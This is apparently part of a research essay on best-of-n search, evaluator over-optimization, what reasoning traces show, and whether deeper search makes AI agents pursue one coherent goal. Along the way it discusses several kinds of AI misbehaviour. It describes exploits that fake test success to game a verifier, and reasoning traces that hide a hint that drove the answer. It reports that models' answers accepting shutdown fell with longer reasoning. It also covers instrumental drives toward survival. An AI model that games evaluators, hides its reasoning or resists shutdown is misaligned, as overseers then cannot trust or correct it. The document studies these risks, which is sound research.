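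Removing the false statement from only the verifier's prompt reduced these failures, so at least some of them came from the checking step. A separate check that did not depend on the statement also recovered more correct programs than extra samples or extra tests did. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to mislead, but the result shows the value of an independent evaluator.

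Better verifiers raise the limit on what best-of-n can achieve. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that finer-grained scores, repeated evaluation and judging separate criteria individually each improved a language model's verdicts on long agent runs, and that the better verdicts improved best-of-n selection.

### When the evaluator ranks a flaw first

In Iyengar's formula, success levels off but never falls. Success can fall, however, when a program always takes the top-scoring candidate and the evaluator gives its highest scores to wrong ones.

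Suppose each sample is correct with probability 0.1 and is an exploit with probability 0.001. An exploit here is a wrong answer that earns a high score through a flaw in the scoring, such as a program that makes the test harness report success. The verifier is perfect except that it ranks exploits above everything else. Best-of-n then returns a correct answer only if the *n* samples include no exploit and at least one correct answer. The chance of no exploit is 0.999ⁿ. From this we subtract the chance that every sample is an ordinary wrong answer, which is 0.899ⁿ:

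$$P_n = 0.999^n - 0.899^n$$

| Samples (*n*) | At least one correct sample | Returns a correct answer | Returns an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 65% | 1% |
| 45 | 99% | 95% | 4% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 90% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% | 63% |

The flaw hardly matters for the first ten samples. The chance of success peaks at about 95% near *n* = 45, when the samples almost always include a correct answer. After that, each extra sample mainly adds a chance of an exploit. At *n* = 5,000 the program returns an exploit 99% of the time. By then it very consistently pursues what the evaluator ranks highest, which is no longer the intended task.

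This decline toward zero depends on the verifier ranking exploits above correct answers. If the verifier accepted both and the program chose at random among the accepted candidates, success would level off at 0.1/0.101, or about 99%.

A better verifier delays the decline. If it caught nine in ten exploits and ranked only the rest first, success would peak at 99% near *n* = 66, then fall to 90% at *n* = 1,000 and 37% at *n* = 10,000. It would therefore take about ten times as many samples to produce the same loss.

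Limiting *n* avoids the decline, but the right limit depends on the question. If a correct answer turns up only once in a hundred samples, accuracy peaks at 72%, near *n* = 240. Stopping at 45 would give 35% on that question, and going on to 240 would lower accuracy on the easier question from 95% to 79%. A program can also save attempts by giving up on questions the model is unlikely to solve. Concentrating attempts on solvable questions saves tokens too, because correct samples were shorter than incorrect ones in every workload in *Give Up to Get More* (2026).

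The example assumes that samples are independent, that their chances stay fixed, and that the verifier scores all exploits equally and makes no other mistakes. Real evaluators' scores usually have errors of many sizes, so experiments are needed to find out how often more search makes the results worse.

### Over-optimization in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the "gold" score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then ran best-of-n against the smaller models and measured how the gold score changed.

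The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. With *d* as the square root of the divergence bound given above, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at *d* = α/2β. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested it at up to *n* = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data produced less decline. A larger proposer gained less from the search, since it started from better answers, but over-optimized by about the same amount.

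Their explanation distinguishes ordinary noise from errors at the extremes. If a score equals true quality plus independent noise, both with bell-shaped distributions and equal variance, true quality rises by about half a point on average for each extra point of score. For quality to fall, the evaluator must also make errors at the extremes. For instance, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may learn to favour length, and a deep search then finds answers so long that length makes them worse.

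In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved a bound on the loss that contains a similar trade-off. One term shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good response. Another grows in proportion to √*n*, because a larger sample also includes more unusual responses that the reward model misjudges.

They also tested four reward models with 8,192 samples per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. On school mathematics, selecting answers with the smallest reward model lowered Phi-3-Mini's accuracy by 5.6% compared with no search, while selecting with the largest, which has 7 billion parameters, raised it by 13.1%.

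Their remedy, which they call pessimism, uses a fixed setting to cap the factor by which any response can become more likely. In best-of-n, that factor can grow with *n*. The program sets a threshold, accepts each sample with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold, and returns the first one accepted. With the smallest reward model, pessimism turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain. With the largest, it gained 12.4%, slightly less than best-of-n, and many of the differences between the two methods were within the margin of error.

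Under fairly general conditions, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) showed in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, average true quality follows one of four patterns as *n* grows. It rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. In the exploit example it rises and then falls, because the bottom 89.9% of the model's possible outputs, ranked by score, are wrong, the next 10% are correct and the top 0.1% are exploits.

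When true quality has a single peak as search increases, the peak is easy to find if some true scores are available. HedgeTune, a procedure proposed by Khalaf and colleagues, uses a set of responses with both evaluator scores and true scores to calculate where further search stops helping. It can tune *n* or the strength λ of soft best-of-*n*, which picks candidate *i* with probability proportional to e^(λ*r*ᵢ), where *r*ᵢ is the candidate's evaluator score. The choice is random at λ = 0 and becomes ordinary best-of-*n* at very large λ. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the relationship between score and quality for only the top 5% of 60,000 responses. From about 50 samples onwards, tuned soft best-of-*n* did 10% better than ordinary best-of-*n*.

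How much search an evaluator can bear also depends on its training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons that trained the reward model and *K* is the allowed divergence from the original model. Since *K* is roughly log *n* for best-of-n, the useful number of samples grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The gain itself grows very slowly. Raising *M* from 600 to 300,000, the range in their experiments, increases √log *M* by only 40%.

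The prediction for *M* fitted the measurements closely, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. Like Gao's experiment, this one used a large reward model in place of people, so the results don't measure any gap between that model and what people want.

Developers can also use a small pilot to choose how much to search. Iyengar fits his success formulas to a pilot, typically with 8 to 64 labelled samples per task, and uses them to divide a budget between models, samples and verification. Across seven benchmarks, the resulting allocations came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule he tried, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

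All these calculations assume that the proposer does not try to exploit the evaluator, so exploits appear only by chance. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might stop holding once models were capable enough to manipulate the evaluator deliberately. In the exploit example, if the proposer wrote exploits ten times as often, in 1% of samples, the best achievable success rate would fall from 95% to 73%, and it would be reached at 23 samples instead of 45.

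## Search inside the reasoning trace

When an ordinary program runs a search, a researcher can inspect every candidate and every score. A reasoning model does all of its searching in one stream of text. Take the puzzle of making 24 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 by ordinary arithmetic, using each number once. A trace might run like this:

| What the model writes | Move |
|---|---|
| 5 × 7 − 3 − 2 | Proposing a candidate |
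| That makes 30, and the target is 24 | Checking |
| Too high, so drop 5 × 7 and start from 3 × 7 = 21 | Backtracking |
| That leaves 3 to find from 5 and 2 | Setting a subgoal |
| 5 − 2 = 3, so 3 × 7 + 5 − 2 | Proposing a candidate |
| 21 + 5 − 2 = 24 | Checking |

*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a paper on training a reasoning model, separates checking from backtracking in the same way. A check compares a result with a known condition, and a backtrack abandons a failed line for another. The paper labels steps that only restate an earlier result as "other".

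In the trace, the model proposes, evaluates and selects, but loosely. There are at most 7,680 ways to combine the four numbers (24 orders, 64 choices of operators and 5 ways to place the brackets). A program could try them all, but the model tried two. A tree search would also have a rule for returning to neglected branches, which the trace lacks.

The written moves might not be the real search. If the network had already computed 3 × 7 + 5 − 2 before it wrote anything, the failed attempt at 30 would have played no part in finding the solution.

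### How training strengthens checking and backtracking

DeepSeek's researchers never told R1-Zero to check its work or backtrack, but reinforcement learning strengthens these moves if they lead to correct answers more often. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a question include a backtrack, and 40% of those succeed, compared with 20% of the others. The mean reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation about 0.46, so attempts with a backtrack have an average advantage of about +0.22 and the others −0.22. Each update then makes backtracking slightly more likely. If no attempt includes a backtrack, the update can't reinforce backtracking.

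Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested this on Countdown, a game like the 24 puzzle but with a different target each time. They trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Both started poor at the game. Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate after about 30 steps, and it finished at about 60% accuracy, while Llama reached only 30%. Before this training, Qwen already checked its work and backtracked more than Llama.

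The researchers then showed Llama worked solutions that contained such moves and repeated the reinforcement learning, after which Llama matched Qwen. It did just as well when all the worked solutions had wrong answers, so it was learning the moves and not the answers. When the researchers instead gave it examples padded to the same length with placeholder tokens, it stayed at 30–35%, so the extra length alone did not help.

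Training also reduced the use of moves that did not help. A version of Llama that had seen four kinds of move kept checking and backtracking, but it set fewer subgoals and reasoned backwards from the target less often. Countdown suits trial and error, so training on another task might well have preserved a different set of moves.

Late in training, Qwen mostly stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". It listed one attempt after another and stopped at the one that worked. It must still have been comparing the results with the target without writing the comparisons down, so counting written checks would have underestimated how much it checked.

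These models had 3 billion parameters and date from 2024. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what already appears in successful attempts, which should hold for a model of any size. Newer models are less likely to start where Llama did, because their pretraining text probably includes many reasoning traces.

### Why long computations need written steps

Almost all language models are transformers, networks in which each run passes information up through a fixed stack of layers. A result that appears in a high layer can reach a low layer only if the model outputs it as a token, which the next run takes as input.

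Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this into a number. They counted the longest chain of simple operations, each waiting for the one before, that a model can complete between one readable token and the next. For the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 27 billion parameters, the chain has at most

$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$$

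operations, where *T* is the length of the text in tokens. Doubling the text adds only 20 operations to a single run. Writing one more token, on the other hand, gives the model a whole further run that can build on the last, so a trace of a thousand tokens allows a chain up to a thousand times longer.

The formula is an upper bound on what the design permits, and a trained network may use far less. Some researchers have proposed models that pass internal numbers instead of words from one run to the next, and the argument would fail for these models.

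*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) defines a related measure that a developer can calculate before training a model. Across models with public weights, it mostly follows the number of layers, and it has grown slowly over recent years. This is consistent with the slow growth in what models can do without a reasoning trace. Without one, GPT-5.5 can still only answer questions that take a person about three minutes. This evidence is only suggestive, since OpenAI has not published the design of GPT-5.5.

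So a model that solves a problem needing hours of step-by-step work must be doing much of that work in its trace or with its tools. This argument doesn't apply to short problems. For example, many people can solve the 24 puzzle within three minutes, and a strong 2026 model may not need its trace to do so.

### Deleting, altering and cutting off steps

One way to test whether a reasoning step matters is to delete it and see if the answer changes. In the experiments in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), deleting or otherwise changing a single step had no meaningful effect in the vast majority of cases. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since a trace often contains the same result several times and the model can pick it up from another place. A step can therefore contribute to the answer even if deleting it doesn't change the answer.

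Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, instead stopped the model after each sentence of its reasoning trace, made it answer immediately, and recorded the answer and the probability it assigned to that answer. They tested three open models (OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Google's gemma-4-26B) on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions.

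Confidence in the final answer tended to rise sharply at a single sentence. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics, the biggest jump in confidence from one sentence to the next was typically 4.6 times the second biggest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the biggest jump the commitment boundary. Before it, many traces went through other answers, to which the model assigned an average probability of 0.69 and which it later dropped. These earlier answers look like candidates in a real search.

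The text after the boundary had much less effect on the model's answer. The researchers altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME problems and then asked for the answer again. The model kept its original answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers up to the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. When they changed half the numbers, it kept its answer in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively.

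The comparison slightly understates the later text's influence, because in those runs the model still had all its earlier working intact. When half of the later numbers were wrong, more than a quarter of the answers changed, so the model was still using that text. But it seldom needed the later text, much of which hedged or rechecked without changing the answer. Gemma usually reached the boundary after only 13–23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

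Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured single steps in another way. They had a model continue 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, and compared how often the continuations reached the trace's own final answer. The difference is the step's advantage,

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where *V*(*s*) is the success rate from the text *s* so far and *Q*(*s*, *a*) the rate once the model has added step *a*. In one trace on a geometry problem, the model twice wondered whether it had made a mistake. The first time, the rate did not move. The second time, it found a wrong sign in the position of a point, and the rate rose from about 52% to about 94%.

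The two doubts look alike in the text of a trace. When Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the important steps, the models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. Even a model trained for the task was poor at finding important steps in traces that ended in a correct answer. Counting phrases like "let me check" is therefore a bad way to measure how much a model searches.

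Du and colleagues found that few steps mattered in small Qwen3 models, and that thinking mode raised from 24% to 61% the share of responses whose chance of success stayed above 50% from the first step onward. They conclude that longer thinking helps mainly because the model has effectively solved more of the problems before it begins. Their results don't show this, because the success rate at the first step also depends on the reasoning still to come. A model that always solved the 24 puzzle on its tenth try would have a 100% success rate from the first step, before it had found the answer.

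Cutting the trace short separates these cases. Scalena and colleagues found that at the start of almost all of gpt-oss-20b's mathematics traces, the model had no confident answer. But they had already excluded the traces in which the model could answer correctly without any reasoning, so their results show how an answer forms when reasoning is needed, but not how often it is needed.

### Traces that leave out what drove the answer

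A trace is faithful if it mentions whatever determined the answer. To test this, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. If the model follows the hint but its trace derives B from the facts of the question alone, the trace is unfaithful.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reports such tests on 12 reasoning models. Longer traces were not reliably more faithful. GPT-OSS-120B wrote some of the shortest traces, with a median of 951 tokens. A language-model judge rated 84.9% of them faithful, the second-highest rate. OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote the longest, with a median of 3,818 tokens, and ranked tenth, with 56.9% rated faithful.

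The same tests compared traces with the answers users see. A keyword search found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. The search is a rough measure because it would also count a trace that mentioned the expert only to dismiss the advice. Still, someone who wants to know why a model chose B will learn much more from the trace than from the answer.

In the unfaithful cases, the visible search is a rationalization. The model may write as if it were proposing, checking and accepting an answer that the hint had already determined, so the trace doesn't show what standard the model is using. Following a hint takes so little computation that the model can do it in a single forward pass, and the text it writes afterwards need not reflect how it chose the answer. Rationalization seems to be less common when the model needs the trace to perform well.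 Du and colleagues cite earlier studies in which traces tended to be faithful in such cases.

### The dispute over puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested whether reasoning models could follow a long search through to the end. They used four puzzles that they could make harder step by step, and checked every move with a simulator. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

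The models did well up to a point and then failed almost completely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with 5 disks, which take 31 moves, but the models began to fail at around 8 disks, which take 255. Near the point of failure, their traces became shorter, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the right solution early in its trace and then went on exploring wrong ones. On harder puzzles it found the solution late, and on the hardest it often stuck with an early mistake.

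*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, attributed the failures to the tests. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the simulator marked every model wrong. In the Tower of Hanoi, some models had written that they would stop to keep the answer from getting too long. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, and they nearly always got it right, though there were few trials.

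The length of the answer doesn't fully explain the failures. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens would run out at 12 or 13 disks, well after the failures began. Lawsen thinks the models stopped early rather than running out of tokens. Small slips could also cause a collapse like this without any loss of understanding. If a model writes each move correctly 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, it finishes 8 disks 77% of the time, 10 disks 36% of the time and 12 disks 2% of the time. But the slips were not this regular, since Claude got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks and went wrong before move 50 with 12.

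The Tower of Hanoi is a weak test of search because a simple rule determines every move. Textbooks also print the program that Lawsen asked for, so a model could write it from memory. River Crossing with three pairs is a better test, and Lawsen's objections don't cover it. It can be solved in 11 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed it, typically after about four valid moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of it in training, which would mean that their search worked best on familiar puzzles.

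The thresholds in the original experiments were measured on o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best agents of 2026 have METR time horizons of well over a working day, so a collapse after a few dozen dependent steps is not a general limit on current reasoning models. However, those agents can write and run programs, which is the workaround Lawsen proposed, so their success doesn't show whether a 2026 model could write out a thousand moves without running code or making a mistake.

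### When longer reasoning gives worse answers

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which more reasoning makes a model less accurate. In one simple task, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, given some irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits it has. With little reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time. As its reasoning budget rose, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%. When irrelevant Python code replaced the probabilities, its accuracy fell to about 80%, while that of OpenAI's o3 improved.

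In the traces, the models noticed the simple answer, then went back to the distracting numbers and tried to use them. The problem was worse when a question resembled a famous puzzle such as the birthday paradox. Models then tended to apply the elaborate solution they remembered, even if the question was only how many rooms there were. On these questions, o3 did better with more distractors, apparently because they made the famous puzzle harder to recognize.

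Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study predict the grades best. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to study and more to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing it a few students with their real grades largely fixed this. More search had turned up more plausible theories, and the model could not tell which were wrong until it had real grades to check them against. Best-of-n sampling has a similar problem when it draws too many samples and the evaluator is flawed.

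Gema and colleagues varied reasoning length in two ways. They asked models for more or less reasoning, and they separately sampled five responses to each question and ranked them by length. The second method showed larger effects. On the fruit question with five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest responses to 30% for its longest. But a response may be long because the model got confused early on, in which case the confusion caused both the length and the error. R1 showed no such drop when the researchers set the reasoning budget. Opus 4's accuracy fell under both methods, so its decline is better evidence that the added reasoning lowered accuracy.

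The models also answered multiple-choice questions about being switched off. With more reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. For o3 the share rose from 72% to 76%, and for R1 it hardly changed. On most of the other safety questions, the trends were flat or noisy. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers show no sign that longer reasoning pushes different models towards the same preference.

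All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may well be unaffected by an irrelevant remark about probability. The losses also appeared only on tasks designed to cause them, and longer reasoning did no harm on standard arithmetic tests. In more recent work on ordinary problems, Scalena and colleagues stopped models at about the commitment boundary and saved up to 55% of the tokens with almost no loss of accuracy, so the reasoning after that point mostly made no difference.

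### Longer traces and deeper search

A longer trace adds computation, but it adds search only if the extra tokens test new candidates. On the 24 puzzle, a model could write 500 tokens that test twenty combinations, or 500 tokens that recompute 5 × 7 − 3 − 2 in several ways and get 30 each time.

Real traces get longer both by considering more candidates and by repeating themselves. In Scalena and colleagues' mathematics traces, those that went through at least one other answer first averaged about 690 tokens, compared with about 310 for those that went straight to the final answer. After the boundary, the additional length was mainly restatement.

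Starting a new trace may not widen the search much either. When gpt-oss-20b attempted the same problem more than once, the sets of intermediate answers in any two traces typically had an overlap of 0.71, where 1 means the sets are identical. The model seems to go through the same few likely mistakes, often at similar points in the trace. This helps if it reaches the right answer soon after them, but if a problem needs an unusual idea, many long traces could fail in the same way.

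This complicates experiments that increase reasoning effort and look for a change in what a model pursues. The setting controls length only loosely. Gema and colleagues found a modest correlation between the requested token budget and the number of tokens used, and token count is a poor measure of search. If a model behaves the same at high effort as at low, it may have searched further and kept the same aim, or it may have settled on a choice early and used the remaining tokens to reaffirm it. Cutting the traces short at several points, as Scalena and colleagues did, would help distinguish these cases.

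## The argument that deeper search produces a coherent goal

Much of the extra length in reasoning traces only restates a choice the model has already made. If a model does use extra computation to compare more candidates, some researchers expect it to behave more like an agent with a single goal. Whether they are right depends on what it means to have a goal, and on several assumptions about search, evaluators and training.

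### Goal-directedness and coherence

When someone fetches a cup and fills a kettle, the goal of making tea explains both actions, provided the person knows where the cups are and how to boil water. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can treat a system as having goals when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. In this sense, an agent is goal-directed to the degree that a goal, together with the agent's abilities and beliefs, explains what the agent does.

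MacDermott (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a measurement. Take the simplest case, one choice among *k* options, and a candidate goal that gives option *a* the value *U*(*a*). An agent that pursues this goal imperfectly chooses *a* with probability *p*_β(*a*), which is proportional to e^(β*U*(*a*)). A larger β means a stricter pursuit. The score of the goal is

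$$G(U) = \max_{\beta \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 p_\beta(a) - \log_2 \tfrac{1}{k}\right]$$

where the average runs over the choices the agent really makes. It measures how much better the goal predicts those choices than random guessing would. If an agent repeatedly chooses between two jobs and takes the better-paid one 90% of the time, the goal of earning money scores 0.53 bits. It would score 1 if the agent always took the better-paid job and 0 if the agent did so half the time.

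The result depends on which candidate goals we allow. Hubinger and colleagues note in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that even a bottle cap perfectly optimizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. A useful measure has to exclude goals that only restate the behaviour. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, do so by considering sparse reward functions, which reward only a few situations, and counting an agent as goal-directed if its behaviour is nearly optimal for many of them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also examines the network's internal representations, since the same behaviour can fit several goals.

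Goal-directedness is different from competence. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare an agent's result with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

One of their tasks is to build a tall tower out of blocks, which requires measuring the blocks. Suppose random building gives a tower of 20 cm, and an agent that measures badly could reach 60 cm if it tried its best. If it reaches 40 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.5. An agent that measures well and could reach 100 cm also scores 0.5 if it reaches 60 cm. It is more competent and builds a taller tower, but it puts no more of its ability into the task.

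These measures apply to one task or one kind of choice. Coherence is pursuing the same goal across steps, attempts and contexts, so it concerns how well one goal explains many occasions together. If *G*ᵢ(*U*) is the score of goal *U* on occasion *i*, we can write

$$C = \frac{\max_U \sum_i G_i(U)}{\sum_i \max_U G_i(U)}$$

The denominator allows a different goal for each occasion, while the numerator allows only one goal for all of them. Suppose the better-paid job always has longer hours. An agent that always picks the better pay when one recruiter asks, and the shorter hours when another does, has a perfect score with each recruiter. Neither goal explains both sets of choices, so *C* is 0.5.

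The agent would get *C* = 1 if we allowed the goal "whatever this recruiter emphasizes". An agent that serves each person's wishes in turn can therefore look coherent or incoherent, depending on whether we count serving wishes as a goal. This matters a lot for language models, which mostly act on instructions.

An agent can also be persistent without being coherent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that kept trying where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. But OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. A model may work for a week while gradually forgetting what it was asked to do.

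Coherence is different from giving the same output each time. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) objects to a measure of coherence based on how much a model's errors vary, because by that measure a rock would be extremely coherent. A chess program that breaks ties at random plays a different game every time, but its goal is always to win.

### Four premises

Hubinger and colleagues reason that if an optimizer systematically selects actions to serve an objective, those actions should look like coherent attempts to move the world in one direction.

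Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider a wider class of agents, which need not search explicitly. In their terms, an agent plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. They worry most about broadly scoped goals, which apply over long periods, at large scales, to many kinds of task or in unprecedented situations. Applied to reasoning models, these ideas suggest an argument with four premises:

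1. The more an agent searches before it acts, the more its choice depends on its evaluator and the less on its habits.
2. A broad evaluator gives usable verdicts even in unfamiliar situations.
3. Those verdicts apply one criterion across steps, attempts and contexts.
4. Training on long tasks rewards the agent for keeping to that criterion.

If all of this is true, a deep search selects whatever best serves the criterion in every situation, so the agent acts as if it had one goal.

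It should also take instrumental steps, which help only towards some further end. Nick Bostrom argues in his instrumental convergence thesis that a few such steps, like acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal. Ngo and colleagues cite Stuart Russell's example of a robot that cannot fetch coffee if it is dead. The robot has a reason to survive for as long as its goal takes, which is a few minutes for this errand but could be years for a longer-term goal. They also cite a proof by Alex Turner and colleagues that, in a wide class of environments, optimal agents with randomly chosen goals tend to move towards situations that keep many options open. Later work extended the proof to some agents that fall short of the optimum.

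Hubinger and colleagues assume that search leads to coherence and do not claim to have shown it. In a footnote they call the assumption reasonable and add that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for coherence.

### Where the candidates come from

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) explains what search changes by distinguishing two kinds of optimizer. A direct optimizer works out a response to each new situation as it arises, as tree search does in chess. An amortized optimizer learns a function from situations to good responses in advance, then applies it. With unlimited computation, the direct optimizer would find the best solution, while the amortized one would only reproduce the pattern of solutions in its training data more exactly. Millidge concludes that a direct optimizer can, given enough computation, depart arbitrarily far from its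 earlier behaviour.

A simple model shows how the balance shifts. Let π(*c*) be the probability that habit produces candidate *c*, and let a search with an unlimited supply of candidates weight each one by e^(λ*V*(*c*)), where λ grows with the strength of selection. The odds of choosing *a* over *b* are then

$$\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}\, e^{\lambda\,(V(a)-V(b))}$$

Suppose habit favours *a* by 1,000 to 1 and the evaluator scores *b* one point higher. The two options become equally likely at λ = 6.9. At λ = 14, the search favours *b* by about 1,200 to 1.

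A real search considers a limited number of candidates, which come from the model's learned habits. If a model would write some plan once in a million attempts, best-of-n with 1,000 samples has only a 0.1% chance of considering it. Deeper search gives the evaluator more control over the choice among plans the model is fairly likely to think of, but has almost no effect on the rest. Millidge notes that practical systems nearly always combine direct and amortized optimization, as Go programs do when a learned network guides their tree search. He thought advanced AI would most likely be a mixture dominated by amortized optimization, since planning takes a great deal of computation in open-ended environments with many possible actions and much hidden information.

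However, a search that selects at every step can find plans that the model would almost never produce without search. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and the model proposes each correct step a tenth of the time. If the model samples whole plans, it finds this one about once in ten billion attempts. If it instead samples 44 candidates for each step and the evaluator always recognizes the right one, it finds the plan about 90% of the time, using 440 sampled steps. The result depends heavily on the evaluator, as the argument predicts, but the evaluator has to judge the first step correctly before the other nine exist.

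In a comment on *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a repost of the essay, another reader argues that amortized optimization is one tool for steering towards outcomes. The commenter points to MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that is built from learned networks but still plans, so a system can use habits as components without acting purely out of habit.

Millidge's other reason for doubt has weakened since he wrote. He thought a powerful search would be hard to carry out inside a neural network with a fixed-length run and no loops, but that a search might form across several runs if earlier runs could pass information to later ones. A reasoning trace passes information in this way. He described chain-of-thought prompting as drawing out a very basic form of planning, and reinforcement learning has since strengthened that planning.

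Training may also favour search for a reason that Hubinger and colleagues illustrate with a small model. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the range of behaviours still under consideration. Training has *P* bits to spend. It can spend them on tuning habits, which it must divide among *N* kinds of situation that each need a different response, or on building an ability to search. If an ability to supply *x* bits of search in any situation costs *f*(*x*) bits to build, the total for each situation is

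$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose *P* is 10,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x*². With 10 kinds of situation, habits alone provide 1,000 bits per situation, and the best mixture of habits and search provides 1,002.5. With 1,000 kinds of situation, habits alone provide only 10 bits per situation, while putting everything into search provides 100. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. It assumes that one search method serves every situation, which is more plausible for a language model's trace than for most earlier programs. The model gives a reason to expect search when tasks are varied, but it doesn't show what the search would aim for.

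### Evaluators in unfamiliar situations

A learned evaluator is itself an amortized optimizer. It maps a situation and a candidate to a judgment, and Millidge doubts that any current neural network can do this accurately far outside its training data. The verifiers trained on mathematics, which hardly helped with law or philosophy, are a mild example, since a multiple-choice law question is much closer to mathematics than a decision about whether to deceive a colleague is.

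How much this damages the argument depends on how the evaluator fails. If its errors vary irregularly from one situation to the next, deeper search favors options the evaluator overrates as well as options that do well on the criterion. The noisier the evaluator, the smaller the share of any gain in score that reflects the criterion rather than chance errors. An agent that searches deeply in unfamiliar situations would then seem erratic.

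If the errors are all in the same direction, the agent stays coherent but pursues the wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent earned rewards for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. In training, boxes outnumbered keys, so another key was always useful. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the agent competently collected keys it didn't need. They call this goal misgeneralization, as opposed to capability misgeneralization, in which the agent becomes incompetent.

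They add that better planning can make this worse. Consider an agent with one model that predicts the results of its actions and another that scores those results. If the scoring model has a consistent bias, improving the predictions makes the agent better at reaching the wrong outcome. The argument therefore holds even if the evaluator is wrong, as long as it is wrong in the same way everywhere.

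Ngo and colleagues give a reason to expect this kind of regularity from language models. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback to follow instructions, also followed them in French, although its training instructions were mainly in English. Ngo and colleagues think it had learned a general representation of obedience, and that other goals will likewise rest on general concepts acquired in pretraining. One example from closely related languages is weak evidence that an evaluator's verdicts would stay consistent in very strange situations, but it does show that an evaluator can generalize beyond the cases on which people gave feedback.

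### One criterion or several

An agent has no single overall aim if its evaluator takes its standard from each task, as DeepSeek's proof verifier does. The third premise therefore holds only if the standard stays the same across tasks.

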